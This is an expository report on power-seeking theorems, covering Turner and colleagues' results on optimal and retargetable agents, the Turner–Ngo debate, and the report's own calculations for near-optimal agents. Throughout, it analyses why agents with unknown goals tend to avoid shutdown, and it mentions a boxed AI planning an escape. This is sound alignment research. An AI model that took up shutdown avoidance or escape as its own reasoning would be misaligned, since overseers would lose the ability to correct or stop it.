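# Predicting what boundedly rational agents will choose: relaxing the optimality assumption in power-seeking theorems

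## What power-seeking theorems assume about the agent

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about agents whose goals are unknown. They show that, in many environments, an agent that makes the best possible choice at every step will keep its options open and avoid shutdown for most of the goals it might have. AI safety researchers developed them to find out whether there is more than an analogy with ambitious humans behind the old worry that advanced AI would resist correction and gather resources whatever its task.

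The theorems are about optimal agents. People, animals and trained AI systems are bounded agents because their knowledge, computation or search is too limited to find optimal policies in general. Applying the theorems to them also requires an account of how they choose, and researchers disagree about what that account must include.

### Instrumental convergence

Before the power-seeking theorems, Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear "unless explicitly counteracted". He thought a system that pursues a goal, even a harmless one, would come to model its own operation and try to improve itself.

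Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His plainest example is self-preservation. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it survives, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. He pointed out that people with very different aims fill in tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with those aims, not because they have a drive to do it.

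Bostrom's thesis already depends on the agent's ability, because an agent acts on an instrumental reason only if it recognises that reason. He held that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise such reasons, so he worked mostly with a hypothetical superintelligence whose reasoning far exceeds any human's. He did not formally specify how much intelligence the argument needs.

Critics, among them the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, suspected that the concern about power-seeking AI came from reading human instincts into machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to clarify the dispute in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021) by proving what happens in a well-defined class of models. To get theorems, they had to replace "highly intelligent agent" with an exact definition, and they chose "agent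 that follows an optimal policy".

### Markov decision processes

The models are Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. This distribution doesn't depend on how the agent reached the current state. Turner and colleagues assume that both sets are finite and that the agent can observe its current state.

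A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each state, and it stands for the agent's goal. The discount rate $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later reward counts: a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now has weight $\gamma^t$. The value of following policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is the expected discounted total,

$$V_R^{\pi}(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t)\right],$$

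and the optimal value $V_R^{*}(s,\gamma)$ is the highest value that any policy achieves. A policy that achieves it everywhere is optimal.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses a simplified version of the arcade game Pac-Man, which will be the example for the rest of this section. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he can get a cherry or an apple. Suppose that going right takes him to a junction, where he picks one of the two fruits on his next move. Death, cherry and apple are terminal states. Once the agent reaches one, it stays there whatever it does and collects that state's reward at every step.

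Now suppose death gives a reward of 4 per step, the cherry gives 5, and every other state gives 0. Going left has a discounted return of $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Going right to the cherry has a return of $5\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$, because the larger reward arrives one step later. At $\gamma=0.9$ these returns are 36 and 40.5, so the optimal policy goes right. At $\gamma=0.5$ they are 4 and 2.5, so it goes left into the ghost. The optimal policy switches at $\gamma=0.8$ even though the reward function stays the same and only the discount factor changes.

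### POWER and optimality probability

Turner and colleagues define two quantities on such models. The first, POWER, measures what a state is good for. They begin from a view in philosophy on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP the optimal value $V_R^{*}(s,\gamma)$ measures how well an agent at $s$ can achieve the goal $R$, so the average of that number over many goals measures how well it can achieve goals in general. For a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions,

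$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V_R^{*}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

The subtraction removes the reward of the agent's current state, which the agent cannot control. The total would grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the factor in front turns it into an average reward per step.

In the Pac-Man example, suppose each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A dead agent has no choices left and can expect 1/2 per step, the mean of one draw. At the junction the agent takes the better of two fruits, and the expected maximum of two draws is 2/3. At the start, when $\gamma$ is close to 1, the agent has its pick of three final states and expects 3/4. (The general formula for $n$ draws is $n/(n+1)$.)

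An option adds less to POWER if the agent can have it only some of the time. In one example from Turner and colleagues, the agent can either stay in its current state or alternate with a neighbouring state in which it cannot remain. The current state's POWER is $\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3}+\frac{1}{2}\gamma\right)$. This is nearly 2/3 when $\gamma$ is close to 0 and the agent considers little beyond the next step. It falls to 7/12 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because the agent can occupy the neighbouring state only every other step, even when that state is better.

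An action seeks POWER compared with another action when the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER as the states the other leads to. In the example, going right seeks POWER compared with going left, since 2/3 is more than 1/2.

Optimality probability is the second quantity, and it concerns what the agent does. It is the probability, over the distribution of reward functions, that an action is optimal:

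$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma)=\Pr_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\text{some optimal policy for } R \text{ takes action } a \text{ in state } s\right].$$

With the same uniform rewards, an agent that cares only about the next step compares the reward of death with the reward of the junction. Each is equally likely to be higher, so going right has optimality probability 1/2. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the agent cares more about where it ends up. Each of the three final states is equally likely to be the best, and two of them lie to the right, so the optimality probability of going right rises to 2/3.

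### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

Both quantities depend on $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ puts all its probability on a reward function that rewards only death, then death becomes the state with the most POWER. A listener raised this problem with Alexander Turner, the paper's first author, after a short talk in 2020 that appeared under his online name, TurnTrout. The listener said that averaging over goals requires some way to weight them, and that power seemed to show up only under a particular weighting. Turner replied that he assumed a neutral distribution, with rewards independent and identically distributed across states. The 2021 version of the theorems no longer needs that assumption, because it compares each goal with rearrangements of that goal.

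Take a utility function that assigns 10 to death, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple. (Utility here is just reward at a final state.) There are six ways to hand out the same three numbers, and together they make up the orbit of the function:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Optimal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
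| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |

Survival is optimal in four of the six.

The same argument works for any utility function that ranks death strictly highest. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry gives a function that ranks the cherry highest, and swapping those of death and the apple gives one that ranks the apple highest. These two functions differ because they rank different outcomes highest, and the same swap never turns two different starting functions into the same function. Every function that favours death therefore has two of its own that favour survival. There are two because the environment has one way to die and two ways to live.

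The formal definition of "most" is weaker than the example suggests. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be two quantities that depend on the goal, such as the optimality probabilities of going right and of going left. Turner and colleagues write $f_1\geq_{\text{most}}f_2$ when, in every orbit,

$$\#\{\text{members with } f_1>f_2\}\;\geq\;\#\{\text{members with } f_1<f_2\}.$$

An exact tie satisfies this definition. The theorems rule out ties in a second clause, which states that the reverse relation fails under an extra condition. The definition also covers distributions over reward functions, where an orbit consists of the versions of a distribution produced by relabelling the states. If a distribution treats all states alike, relabelling leaves it unchanged, so its orbit has one member and "for most members" reduces to an inequality between probabilities, such as 2/3 > 1/3.

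The count gives each member of an orbit the same weight. Turner and colleagues note in a footnote that some members may be more likely than others to arise in practice, and later add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. A designer who wants Pac-Man to live will write down one of the four functions that favour life, and one who wants a system to accept shutdown will aim for one of the other two. Several critics, including Thorstad (2024) in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, doubt that such results can support the conclusions people have drawn from them about AI risk.

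### What Turner and colleagues prove

Their result on keeping options open holds for every discount rate. Suppose that swapping the labels of some states turns the set of possible futures after one action into part of the set after a second action. Then, under mild conditions about which states the agent can reach, the second action tends to seek POWER and tends to be optimal, where "tends" means "for most members of every orbit". The proof reuses the swapping argument. Whenever the first action is better for a goal, the second is better for the relabelled goal, so the first is never better for more members of an orbit than the second.

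Turner gave an everyday example on the podcast AXRP in 2021. Someone who needs groceries can phone a friend and either ask for a lift or end the friendship. After ending it, the caller can still do everything else, but without the friend's help. Asking for the lift therefore keeps strictly more options open, and it is optimal for most goals the caller might have.

Turner conceded in the same interview that the requirement is delicate, because the copy has to be exact. The Pac-Man example with the junction fails it because dying takes one step and reaching a fruit takes two, so no relabelling turns the path to death into a path to the cherry. Turner suspected that changing one transition probability by a ten-thousandth should not invalidate the conclusion, but he offered no theorem about near-copies.

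The theorem about final states is much easier to apply. It concerns agents that maximise average reward per step over an endless future, the limiting case in which $\gamma$ equals 1. Such an agent's average reward depends only on the state it settles in or the cycle of states it keeps repeating. Turner and colleagues prove that if one set of these long-run patterns contains a copy of another, and neither overlaps with the remaining patterns, then optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. Optimal policies therefore tend not to end up in any particular resting state if others are available.

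Suppose an MDP represents shutdown as a terminal state. An agent that enters it can never leave, so the only way to end up elsewhere is never to enter. Average-reward agents therefore tend to avoid shutdown altogether. By contrast, a robot that can idle in the middle of a room will tend not to stay there forever, but it may well pass through, because it can leave. In the full Pac-Man game, death by the nearest ghost leads to one final screen, while survival leads to thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to survive, even though the great majority of them look nothing like the game's score.

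The conclusions depend a good deal on how the modeller defines the states. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked what happens if every game of Pac-Man ends on the same "game over" screen. Turner answered that an average-reward agent then has no general tendency to stay alive, since early and late death lead to the same state. Filan said he would not expect a smart agent to behave this way, and Turner agreed that one would then have to consider agents with $\gamma$ high but below 1. The paper offers less for those agents. POWER varies continuously with $\gamma$, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at $\gamma=1$ still does so for discount rates close enough to 1, but Turner and colleagues left the corresponding link for optimality probability to future work. They conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and say they do not yet formally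 understand when POWER-seeking disempowers anyone else.

Optimal agents do not seek POWER by definition. Turner and colleagues show this with a small environment in which the agent has two moves. The first leads to a state from which the agent can reach three final outcomes, with POWER 3/4 under uniform rewards. The second leads to a state that offers only two of those outcomes, with POWER 2/3. Although the first move leads to more POWER, it is optimal with probability only 1/3, against 2/3 for the second. The two shared outcomes take longer to reach through the first state, so the first move is optimal only when the third outcome has the highest reward.

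Turner made the same point on AXRP with a teleportation example. Suppose you can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot, and waiting one step would let you upgrade your device to reach that spot too. The upgrade increases your power, but for almost every destination it is better to leave now. POWER measures how good the best attainable outcome is on average, while optimality probability measures how often an action is optimal, so the two can disagree. They agree when two actions lead to separate sets of final outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. Irreversible choices often have this structure, and most of the argument about AI shutdown relies on such cases.

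### Where optimality enters

In *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* (2020), Turner listed the simplifying assumptions behind his earliest theorems and marked several as already relaxed, including the requirements that the agent be infinitely farsighted and the environment deterministic. The later move to orbits removed the assumption that rewards are identically distributed. The 2021 paper still makes two assumptions from the list: the environment is finite and fully observable, and the agent is optimal. The theory uses the optimality assumption at two separate points.

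The optimality assumption first appears in how the theorems measure a state's value. The formula for POWER uses $V_R^{*}$, the value of the best possible policy, whether or not the agent could find it. In a 2020 talk, Turner gave the example of a person facing a dozen soldiers about to shoot. By the formula, this person is probably still quite powerful. Turner reasoned that human brains are not secure systems, so some bizarre sequence of twitches probably exists that would incapacitate anyone who watched it, and an optimal policy for almost any goal would start with those twitches. But nobody in that position could work them out. Robert Miles, who was in the audience, raised a related puzzle about an AI confined to a box. If a good escape plan exists and the AI can think of it, then measured by optimal value, the AI has the power of an escaped AI before it has done anything. Turner called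 this "the big issue" with measuring power by optimal value. An appendix to the 2021 paper sketches an alternative version of POWER that uses only the policies the agent knows about.

Second, the theorems count the goals for which going right is optimal. To count the goals for which the agent actually goes right, we must also assume that it does whatever is optimal. An optimal agent's choice doesn't depend on how much better the best option is. If the cherry is worth 10 and death 9.99, it picks the cherry as reliably as it would if death were worth 0, so the two goals count equally. An agent that makes small errors in estimating value would die about half the time under the first goal and hardly ever under the second.

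An agent can fail at one of these points and not the other. It may know every available option and still choose carelessly, or it may always choose the best of the few plans it knows it can carry out. The POWER formula overstates what each state is worth to the second kind of agent, which may sensibly prefer a state with a few usable options to one with many options it would never discover.

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that in most real tasks the agent cannot observe everything and "learned policies are rarely optimal". They added that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, though they expected the key conclusions to generalise. On the podcast AXRP, Turner called the restriction to optimal policies "pretty unrealistic in real world settings". He and Tadepalli later wrote that trained agents need not be "even approximately reward-optimal", and argued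 that a wide range of other decision rules also produce power-seeking tendencies.

A model that drops the optimality assumption needs more than one assumption to replace it. One must specify how capable the agent is, meaning which policies it can find and carry out. In the Pac-Man example, an agent that has never learned that the junction leads to fruit cannot act on a preference for cherries, and the four goals that favour survival may do nothing to keep it alive. After Turner's talk, Ben Pace asked him how to tell which plans a given agent can find, since the argument seemed to depend heavily on attainability. Turner suggested limiting the data the agent receives or stopping its search after a set time, but said he did not yet have clean answers.

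The model must also specify the agent's decision rule, which turns its goal and available options into choice probabilities. Suppose Pac-Man knows the whole maze and assigns utility 5 to death, 10 to the cherry and 0 to the apple. If he maximises utility, he always takes the cherry, but if he picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5, he dies in half of his games.

Finally, an agent's behaviour depends on which options it tends to pick, or even consider, before its goal has any influence. Suppose an agent's goal ranks death last, and the agent thinks of two plans at random and carries out the better one. If death, cherry and apple are equally likely to come to mind, it dies only when both plans are "go left", the plan that leads to death, which happens one time in nine. If habit or training makes "go left" come to mind nine times in ten, it dies in 81 per cent of its games, although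 the maze, the goal and the rule for choosing between plans are unchanged.

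## The view that optimal behaviour is a good enough model

The simplest way to deal with these gaps is to keep the optimality assumption and treat it as an approximation. Although no real agent is optimal, one that is good enough at getting what it wants may choose as an optimal agent would on the few questions that matter here, such as whether to let someone shut it down. Researchers could then apply the theorems without first finding out what the agent knows, how it decides or which options it considers.

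### Training pushes policies towards the optimum

The way people build these systems is one reason to expect the approximation to get better. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives reward and adjusts its policy to favour actions that led to more reward. Turner and colleagues pointed out that the field aims to move learned policies towards the optimum, even if few of them reach it. If each new method collects more reward than the last, theorems about the optimum describe the behaviour that the methods are approaching.

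Turner and Tadepalli describe a learner that quickly comes to act optimally. In the Atari adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Their learner is a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among these actions and records the reward from each. It usually picks the action with the best record, but occasionally picks one at random. Each action always gives the same reward, so the learner only has to try all five to find the best. If it picks at random on a tenth of its trials, every action has at least a 2 per cent chance of being chosen on each trial, and after 500 trials the chance that the learner has missed any of them is at most about 0.02 per cent. Turner and Tadepalli prove that this learner has the same tendency as an optimal agent. In every orbit, the reward functions that make it more likely to learn one of the other four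 actions than "down" outnumber those that do the opposite by at least four to one.

The example is an easy case because the agent has only five options and chooses once. If it chose twenty times in a row, there would be about 95 trillion possible sequences, and no learner could try them all.

### Predicting the outcome without the moves

People also make confident predictions about agents that are nowhere near optimal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, used two examples to explain how this is possible in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). If a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can't predict his turns, but you can be sure that you will arrive. In chess, Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell the moves of Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, from those of a lesser grandmaster, so he would guess the same next move for both. But he believed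 Kasparov was the better player, so he expected Kasparov to beat the other grandmaster.

To predict that a friend will get you to the airport in time for your flight, you need to know that he wants you to catch it and that he knows the city and plans well enough to get you there. You don't need to believe that he will take the best route.

Yudkowsky later named this state of mind after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about a superhumanly intelligent character. His editor told him that nobody could write that story. According to *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI alignment encyclopaedia Arbital, as an agent becomes more intelligent, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their final result. The entry makes an exception for domains so simple and closed that we already know the best play.

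Some readers of the essay *Belief in Intelligence* doubted that intelligence has anything to do with our ability to predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. One commented that everyone knows a pinball will end up in the hole, though nobody can calculate its path off the bumpers. Another, in the discussion thread *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, pointed out that about half of many tosses of a fair coin will come up heads, though nobody can predict a single toss.

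A thought experiment in the Arbital entry shows how predicting a chess player differs from predicting a coin. Before each move by Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. A second program, RandomBlue, picks each move at random using your probabilities. Your forecast for the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move from Deep Blue suggests that it has found something better than you had seen, while one from RandomBlue suggests a blunder. With the coin, a machine that copied your probabilities for each toss would produce about half heads, just as the coin does. Your probabilities for single tosses contain everything you know about the coin, but your probabilities for single moves leave out your knowledge that Deep Blue chooses moves based on where they lead.

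We know Deep Blue's goal, but we may not know a future AI system's goal, so the argument then needs the power-seeking theorems, which identify outcomes that are best for most goals. By Vingean reasoning, a capable agent usually reaches outcomes that are good by its own goal, whatever route it takes. Together, these premises support the prediction that the agent will avoid shutdown, even if we know neither its goal nor its next move. In a similar example from Arbital, we find superconducting cables in an alien machine and can guess that they carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for.

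This is a good argument, but it supports a weaker assumption than optimality. Kasparov beat grandmasters without playing perfect chess, because he only had to be better than they were. To avoid shutdown, an agent only has to see that shutdown is bad for its goal and find some way to prevent it. Whether it can do this depends on the agent and on who is trying to shut it down.

### The finite-time conjecture

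Turner and Tadepalli tried to state the approximation as mathematics. Consider a procedure that runs for $t$ steps and then picks an outcome. Let $\theta$ be the goal, and write $p_t(A\mid\theta)$ for the probability that the procedure picks death and $p_t(B\mid\theta)$ for the probability that it picks survival. Suppose that, for each goal, these probabilities approach those of some ideal procedure as $t$ grows. Suppose also that in every orbit the ideal procedure favours survival for at least $n$ times as many members as it favours death. Turner and Tadepalli expect that "under rather mild conditions" the unfinished procedure has the same tendency from some time $T$ onwards:

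$$\exists T\;\;\forall t\geq T:\quad p_t(B\mid\theta)\;\geq^{\,n}_{\text{most}}\;p_t(A\mid\theta).$$

Their example is value iteration, a standard algorithm that starts with a guess at the value of each state and repeatedly updates each guess using the guesses for the states that can follow. In the limit, it finds an optimal policy. If the conjecture is true, stopping value iteration after a long but finite run will still tend to produce a power-seeking policy, even if the first guesses were random. Turner and Tadepalli list the conjecture under future work and don't prove it or specify the mild conditions.

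The proof for a single orbit is short. It excludes goals on which the ideal procedure is indifferent between death and survival. For each remaining goal, there is a time after which the unfinished procedure favours the same option as the ideal one. An orbit has finitely many members, so after the latest of these times, the unfinished procedure favours survival on as many of the remaining goals as the ideal one does.

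But the same $T$ has to work for every orbit. Suppose that in a version of Pac-Man, death, the cherry and the apple are each one move away, $\gamma=0.9$, and the initial value estimates are 10 for death and 0 for each fruit. After $t$ rounds of value iteration, the policy still prefers death to any fruit whose reward per step is higher by less than $0.9^t/(1-0.9^t)$. After 50 rounds that margin is about 0.005, so if the three rewards are 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, the policy chooses death under all six ways of assigning them. More rounds shrink the margin but never to zero, so there are always reward functions whose differences are smaller.

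So the conjecture needs a condition that rules out near-ties, such as a minimum difference between rewards. This condition seems mild. If the rewards in this example are three different whole numbers, seven rounds are enough. A more serious problem for the approximation is that the conjecture puts no limit on $T$. Value iteration has to update every state, and a game like chess has far too many positions for any computer to complete even one round.

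### An agent within ε of the best

Suppose we know only that an agent picks an outcome whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best available. The following calculation, which is original to this report, tests whether the agent still survives for most reward functions. It uses the three outcomes from before, with rewards drawn independently and uniformly from $[0, 1]$.

Let $D$ be the reward for death and $M$ the reward of the better fruit. The probability that both fruits are worth at most $m$ is $m^2$, so $M$ has density $2m$. Death is a permissible choice when $D\geq M-\varepsilon$. If $M=m$, this is certain when $m\leq\varepsilon$, and otherwise it has probability $1-m+\varepsilon$. Therefore

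$$\Pr(\text{death permissible})=\int_0^{\varepsilon}2m\,dm+\int_{\varepsilon}^{1}2m\,(1-m+\varepsilon)\,dm=\frac{1-\varepsilon^3}{3}+\varepsilon.$$

The probability that death is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal is 1/3 when $\varepsilon=0$, which is the optimality probability of death. When $\varepsilon=0.1$ it rises to 43.3 per cent, so the agent has to survive for only 56.7 per cent of reward functions. The agent has to die when death beats both fruits by more than $\varepsilon$, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^3/3$, or 24.3 per cent, so survival is permissible for 75.7 per cent. For the remaining 19 per cent, the agent can do either and stay within the margin.

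| $\varepsilon$ | Agent must survive | Agent may do either | Agent must die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 0% | 33.3% |
| 0.1 | 56.7% | 19.0% | 24.3% |
| 0.2 | 46.9% | 36.0% | 17.1% |
| 0.3 | 37.6% | 51.0% | 11.4% |

Survival is no longer guaranteed for a majority of reward functions once the formula reaches 1/2, at $\varepsilon\approx0.17$. For larger $\varepsilon$, an agent could die for most reward functions and still always be within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward.

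That agent would be peculiar, since it would have to choose death whenever the margin allowed. If the agent instead picks at random among all the permissible outcomes, the three outcomes are interchangeable. Each then has probability 1/3, so the agent survives with probability 2/3 whatever $\varepsilon$ is. Errors threaten the conclusion only if they are biased towards death, as errors from a bad habit might be.

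A richer environment also helps. With $n$ ways to survive instead of two, the same integral gives

$$\Pr(\text{death permissible})=\frac{1-\varepsilon^{n+1}}{n+1}+\varepsilon.$$

With 99 ways to survive and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the agent must survive for 89 per cent of reward functions, and it must survive for a majority of them until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 0.49. This is because the best of 99 independent draws is nearly always close to 1, so death is permissible only if its reward is almost 0.9 or more. If most of the 99 outcomes had similar rewards, as different screens of the same game might for many goals, having so many ways to survive would make less difference.

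But nobody can measure $\varepsilon$, the amount by which a trained system falls short of the best reward, in an environment where the best reward is unknown. An agent that never discovers the fruit may fall far short, however carefully it chooses among the options it has found. A small $\varepsilon$ also barely constrains what a discounting agent does in the distant future. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, rewards after the first 22 steps carry less than a tenth of the total weight. An agent that acts perfectly for 22 steps and then walks into a ghost is still within 0.1 of the best discounted average reward per step.

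### Ngo's objection and Turner's change of mind

In an online exchange with Turner, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said he thought it was misguided to reason about optimal policies at all. He used humans as an example. In a loose sense, evolution trained people for reproductive fitness. The optimal policy for fitness would correspond to the best possible arrangement of neurons, and Ngo supposed that people with such brains would be born already knowing vast amounts of information. Working out what they would do, he argued, doesn't help predict or change what people actually do.

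Turner disagreed at first. He replied that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy. Even if training always stops short of that, he argued, someone whose safety proposal would fail at the optimum should have a strong explanation of why it will work before then. He also thought that optimal behaviour was easier to study, and that anyone who didn't understand it had little hope of understanding near-optimal behaviour.

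He had already noted in a footnote that the convergence proofs apply to tabular algorithms, which keep a separate entry for every state and which nobody uses for serious tasks. Ngo went further, saying that almost none of the interesting convergence results hold for practical systems, which use neural networks to generalise from the states they have visited to those they haven't. He considered a complete table of correct answers a cheat sheet that happens to look like skill in very simple cases. He added that he knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft but could still say useful things about AlphaStar, a program that plays it, such as that it would not take over the world.

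Turner compared his models to the physicist's spherical cow, a simplification that one can correct later. Ngo replied that this cow had infinite mass, so the models seemed to predict that it would roll downhill but actually predicted that it would swallow the hill.

Turner then gave a more careful version of his argument, which is the best defence of the approximation in the exchange. He agreed that some inferences from optimality are bad. If the laws of physics granted godlike powers to anyone who performed a certain convoluted series of actions, nearly every optimal agent would perform it at once, but a real agent might never discover it. Shutdown is different, he argued, because people can already see that most goals go better without it, so a superintelligent agent can see it too. Similarly, Turner could not predict Kasparov's opening but was confident that Kasparov would not let him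 force checkmate in two moves.

This defence considerably narrows the theorems' conclusion, which now covers options that are obvious to us but not those that only an unlimited search would find. It also assumes that the agent has goals of the relevant kind and makes plans to achieve them. Ngo doubted that training on a reward function reliably produces such an agent, and Turner accepted that this was an important part of the problem.

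After years of further work, Turner added to the thread that Ngo's original point about optimal policies had been right and that he himself had been badly wrong to disagree. He called his failure to listen a serious error that had made his work much less useful. By then he no longer thought of capable trained systems as optimisers of their reward function. He still found the theorems interesting, but as results about utility functions that an agent represents internally and uses in planning.

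Ngo's example offers some support to both sides. People are very poor maximisers of reproductive fitness, and many use contraception. Yet most avoid starvation and run from predators, as a perfect fitness maximiser would. A model of optimal behaviour predicts those choices correctly because they matter for almost any human aim and because avoiding starvation doesn't take unlimited intelligence. It gets contraception wrong because people pursue aims other than fitness. Making people more intelligent would not remove that error, and might well make them better at contraception.

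## The view that most decision rules give the same tendency

An agent that picks at random among all outcomes within $\varepsilon$ of the best may be a very poor maximiser. Yet in the three-outcome example it survives with probability 2/3 however large $\varepsilon$ is, so its tendency to survive can't come from being nearly optimal. Turner and Tadepalli argue that the important property in the power-seeking theorems is retargetability, meaning that changing the agent's goal, or some other setting, redirects its choices from one set of outcomes to another. They prove that this property is enough to produce the tendencies that Turner and colleagues had found in optimal agents.

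If this is right, researchers could say what most goals would lead an AI system to do just by showing that its decision rule belongs to a very large family. They could do this without working out exactly how the system decides, even if nobody can compute what it would do for any single goal.

### Retargetability

Let the set $A$ contain only death, and let the set $B$ contain the cherry and the apple. As before, $p(A\mid\theta)$ is the probability that the agent picks an outcome in $A$ when its parameter is $\theta$. The parameter is usually a utility function, but it can be anything whose parts one can rearrange. We write $\phi\cdot\theta$ for the parameter after a rearrangement $\phi$, such as swapping the values of death and the cherry.

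A decision rule is simply retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is one rearrangement $\phi$ such that, for every $\theta$,

$$p(A\mid\theta)>p(B\mid\theta)\;\Longrightarrow\;p(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta)<p(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta).$$

A utility maximiser satisfies this condition, because swapping the utilities of death and the cherry saves it whenever it would have died.

The parameter doesn't have to represent a goal. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples it is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the agent dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number redirects the agent from death to survival. An agent that ignores its parameter and picks one of the three outcomes at random is also retargetable, because it never favours death over survival and so there is nothing to redirect. Despite the name, then, a retargetable agent doesn't have to be one that someone can steer.

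An agent that always chooses death is not retargetable from death to survival, because no setting of the parameter saves it.

Turner and Tadepalli expect useful AI systems to be retargetable because a good training method can produce agents for many tasks, not just for cleaning one room. This is a reason to expect some retargetability, but perhaps not the kind the theorem needs. For example, a robot might let its owner redirect it from the kitchen to the bathroom but have no setting that switches it from accepting shutdown to resisting it.

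### The counting proof

Simple retargetability guarantees that, in every orbit, the parameters that favour survival are at least as numerous as those that favour death. To show that they are at least $n$ times as numerous, Turner and Tadepalli require $n$ rearrangements $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ for each orbit. For every member $\theta$ of the orbit that favours $A$, these must meet three conditions:

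1. Each $\phi_i\cdot\theta$ favours $B$.
2. Each $\phi_i\cdot\theta$ is a parameter that the agent could have.
3. Two different rearrangements never produce the same parameter, even if they start from different members that favour $A$.

The proof is then a matter of counting. Let $O_A$ be the members of an orbit that make $A$ more likely than $B$, and let $O_B$ be those that make $B$ more likely than $A$. Apply $\phi_1$ to every member of $O_A$. The result is a set of the same size, because anyone can undo a rearrangement and recover the original, so two different parameters never become one. Every parameter in the new set is allowed and favours $B$, so the whole set lies inside $O_B$. The same is true for $\phi_2$ and the rest. Since the $n$ new sets don't overlap, their sizes add up:

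$$|O_B|\;\geq\;\left|\bigcup_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i\cdot O_A\right|\;=\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\phi_i\cdot O_A\right|\;=\;n\,|O_A|.$$

For a maximiser in the Pac-Man orbit, $O_A$ contains the two utility functions that rank death highest. Swapping death with each fruit in turn converts these two into the four under which the agent survives.

The counting argument does not assume that the agent maximises anything. That assumption is used only to check that a maximiser meets the theorem's conditions, which other decision rules may also meet. Turner and Tadepalli show that $B$ is at least as likely as $A$ for at least $n/(n+1)$ of the members of each orbit. The theorem allows ties because some members may favour neither $A$ nor $B$.

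Knowledge about the designers can matter because the theorem requires the new parameters to be allowed. Suppose the designers could guarantee that Pac-Man's utility function always ranks death highest. Only two members of the orbit would remain, and both swaps would lead to functions the agent could never have. The theorem would then give no reason to expect survival.

The ban on overlaps also matters, because without it the same assignment can be counted twice. Turner and Tadepalli construct a function on the six ways of assigning the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to death, the cherry and the apple. It favours death for (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1), and a fruit for the other three. Swapping death's number with either fruit's turns each assignment that favours death into one that favours a fruit. The ratio of assignments that favour a fruit to those that favour death is one to one, but counting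 swaps suggests two to one because they reach each fruit-favouring assignment twice.

### What it takes for one set of options to be larger

Checking these conditions separately for every rule and environment would be slow. For rules that choose among outcomes, Turner and Tadepalli give a condition on the options themselves. They describe each option as an outcome lottery, which lists the probability that the option leads to each outcome. Going straight to the cherry is the lottery that gives the cherry probability 1.

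The set $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$ if there are $n$ swaps of outcome labels, each of which maps $A$ to a subset of $B$ and leaves the other copies where they are. Each swap must also leave the agent's full set of options unchanged. In the Pac-Man example, $B$ contains two copies of $A$. One swap exchanges death and the cherry and leaves the apple in place, and the other exchanges death and the apple and leaves the cherry in place.

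The copies don't have to fill the larger set. If Pac-Man has two ways to die and seven ways to survive, six of the seven form three copies of the pair of deaths, and one is left over. If every option leads to one certain outcome, the number of copies, $n$, is the size of the larger set divided by the size of the smaller, rounded down. This number can be very large in a game such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player can reach many more screens by leaving the first room than by staying in it. Turner and Tadepalli proved a 2021 conjecture by Turner and colleagues that if going right leads to 500 times as many options as going left, then going right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

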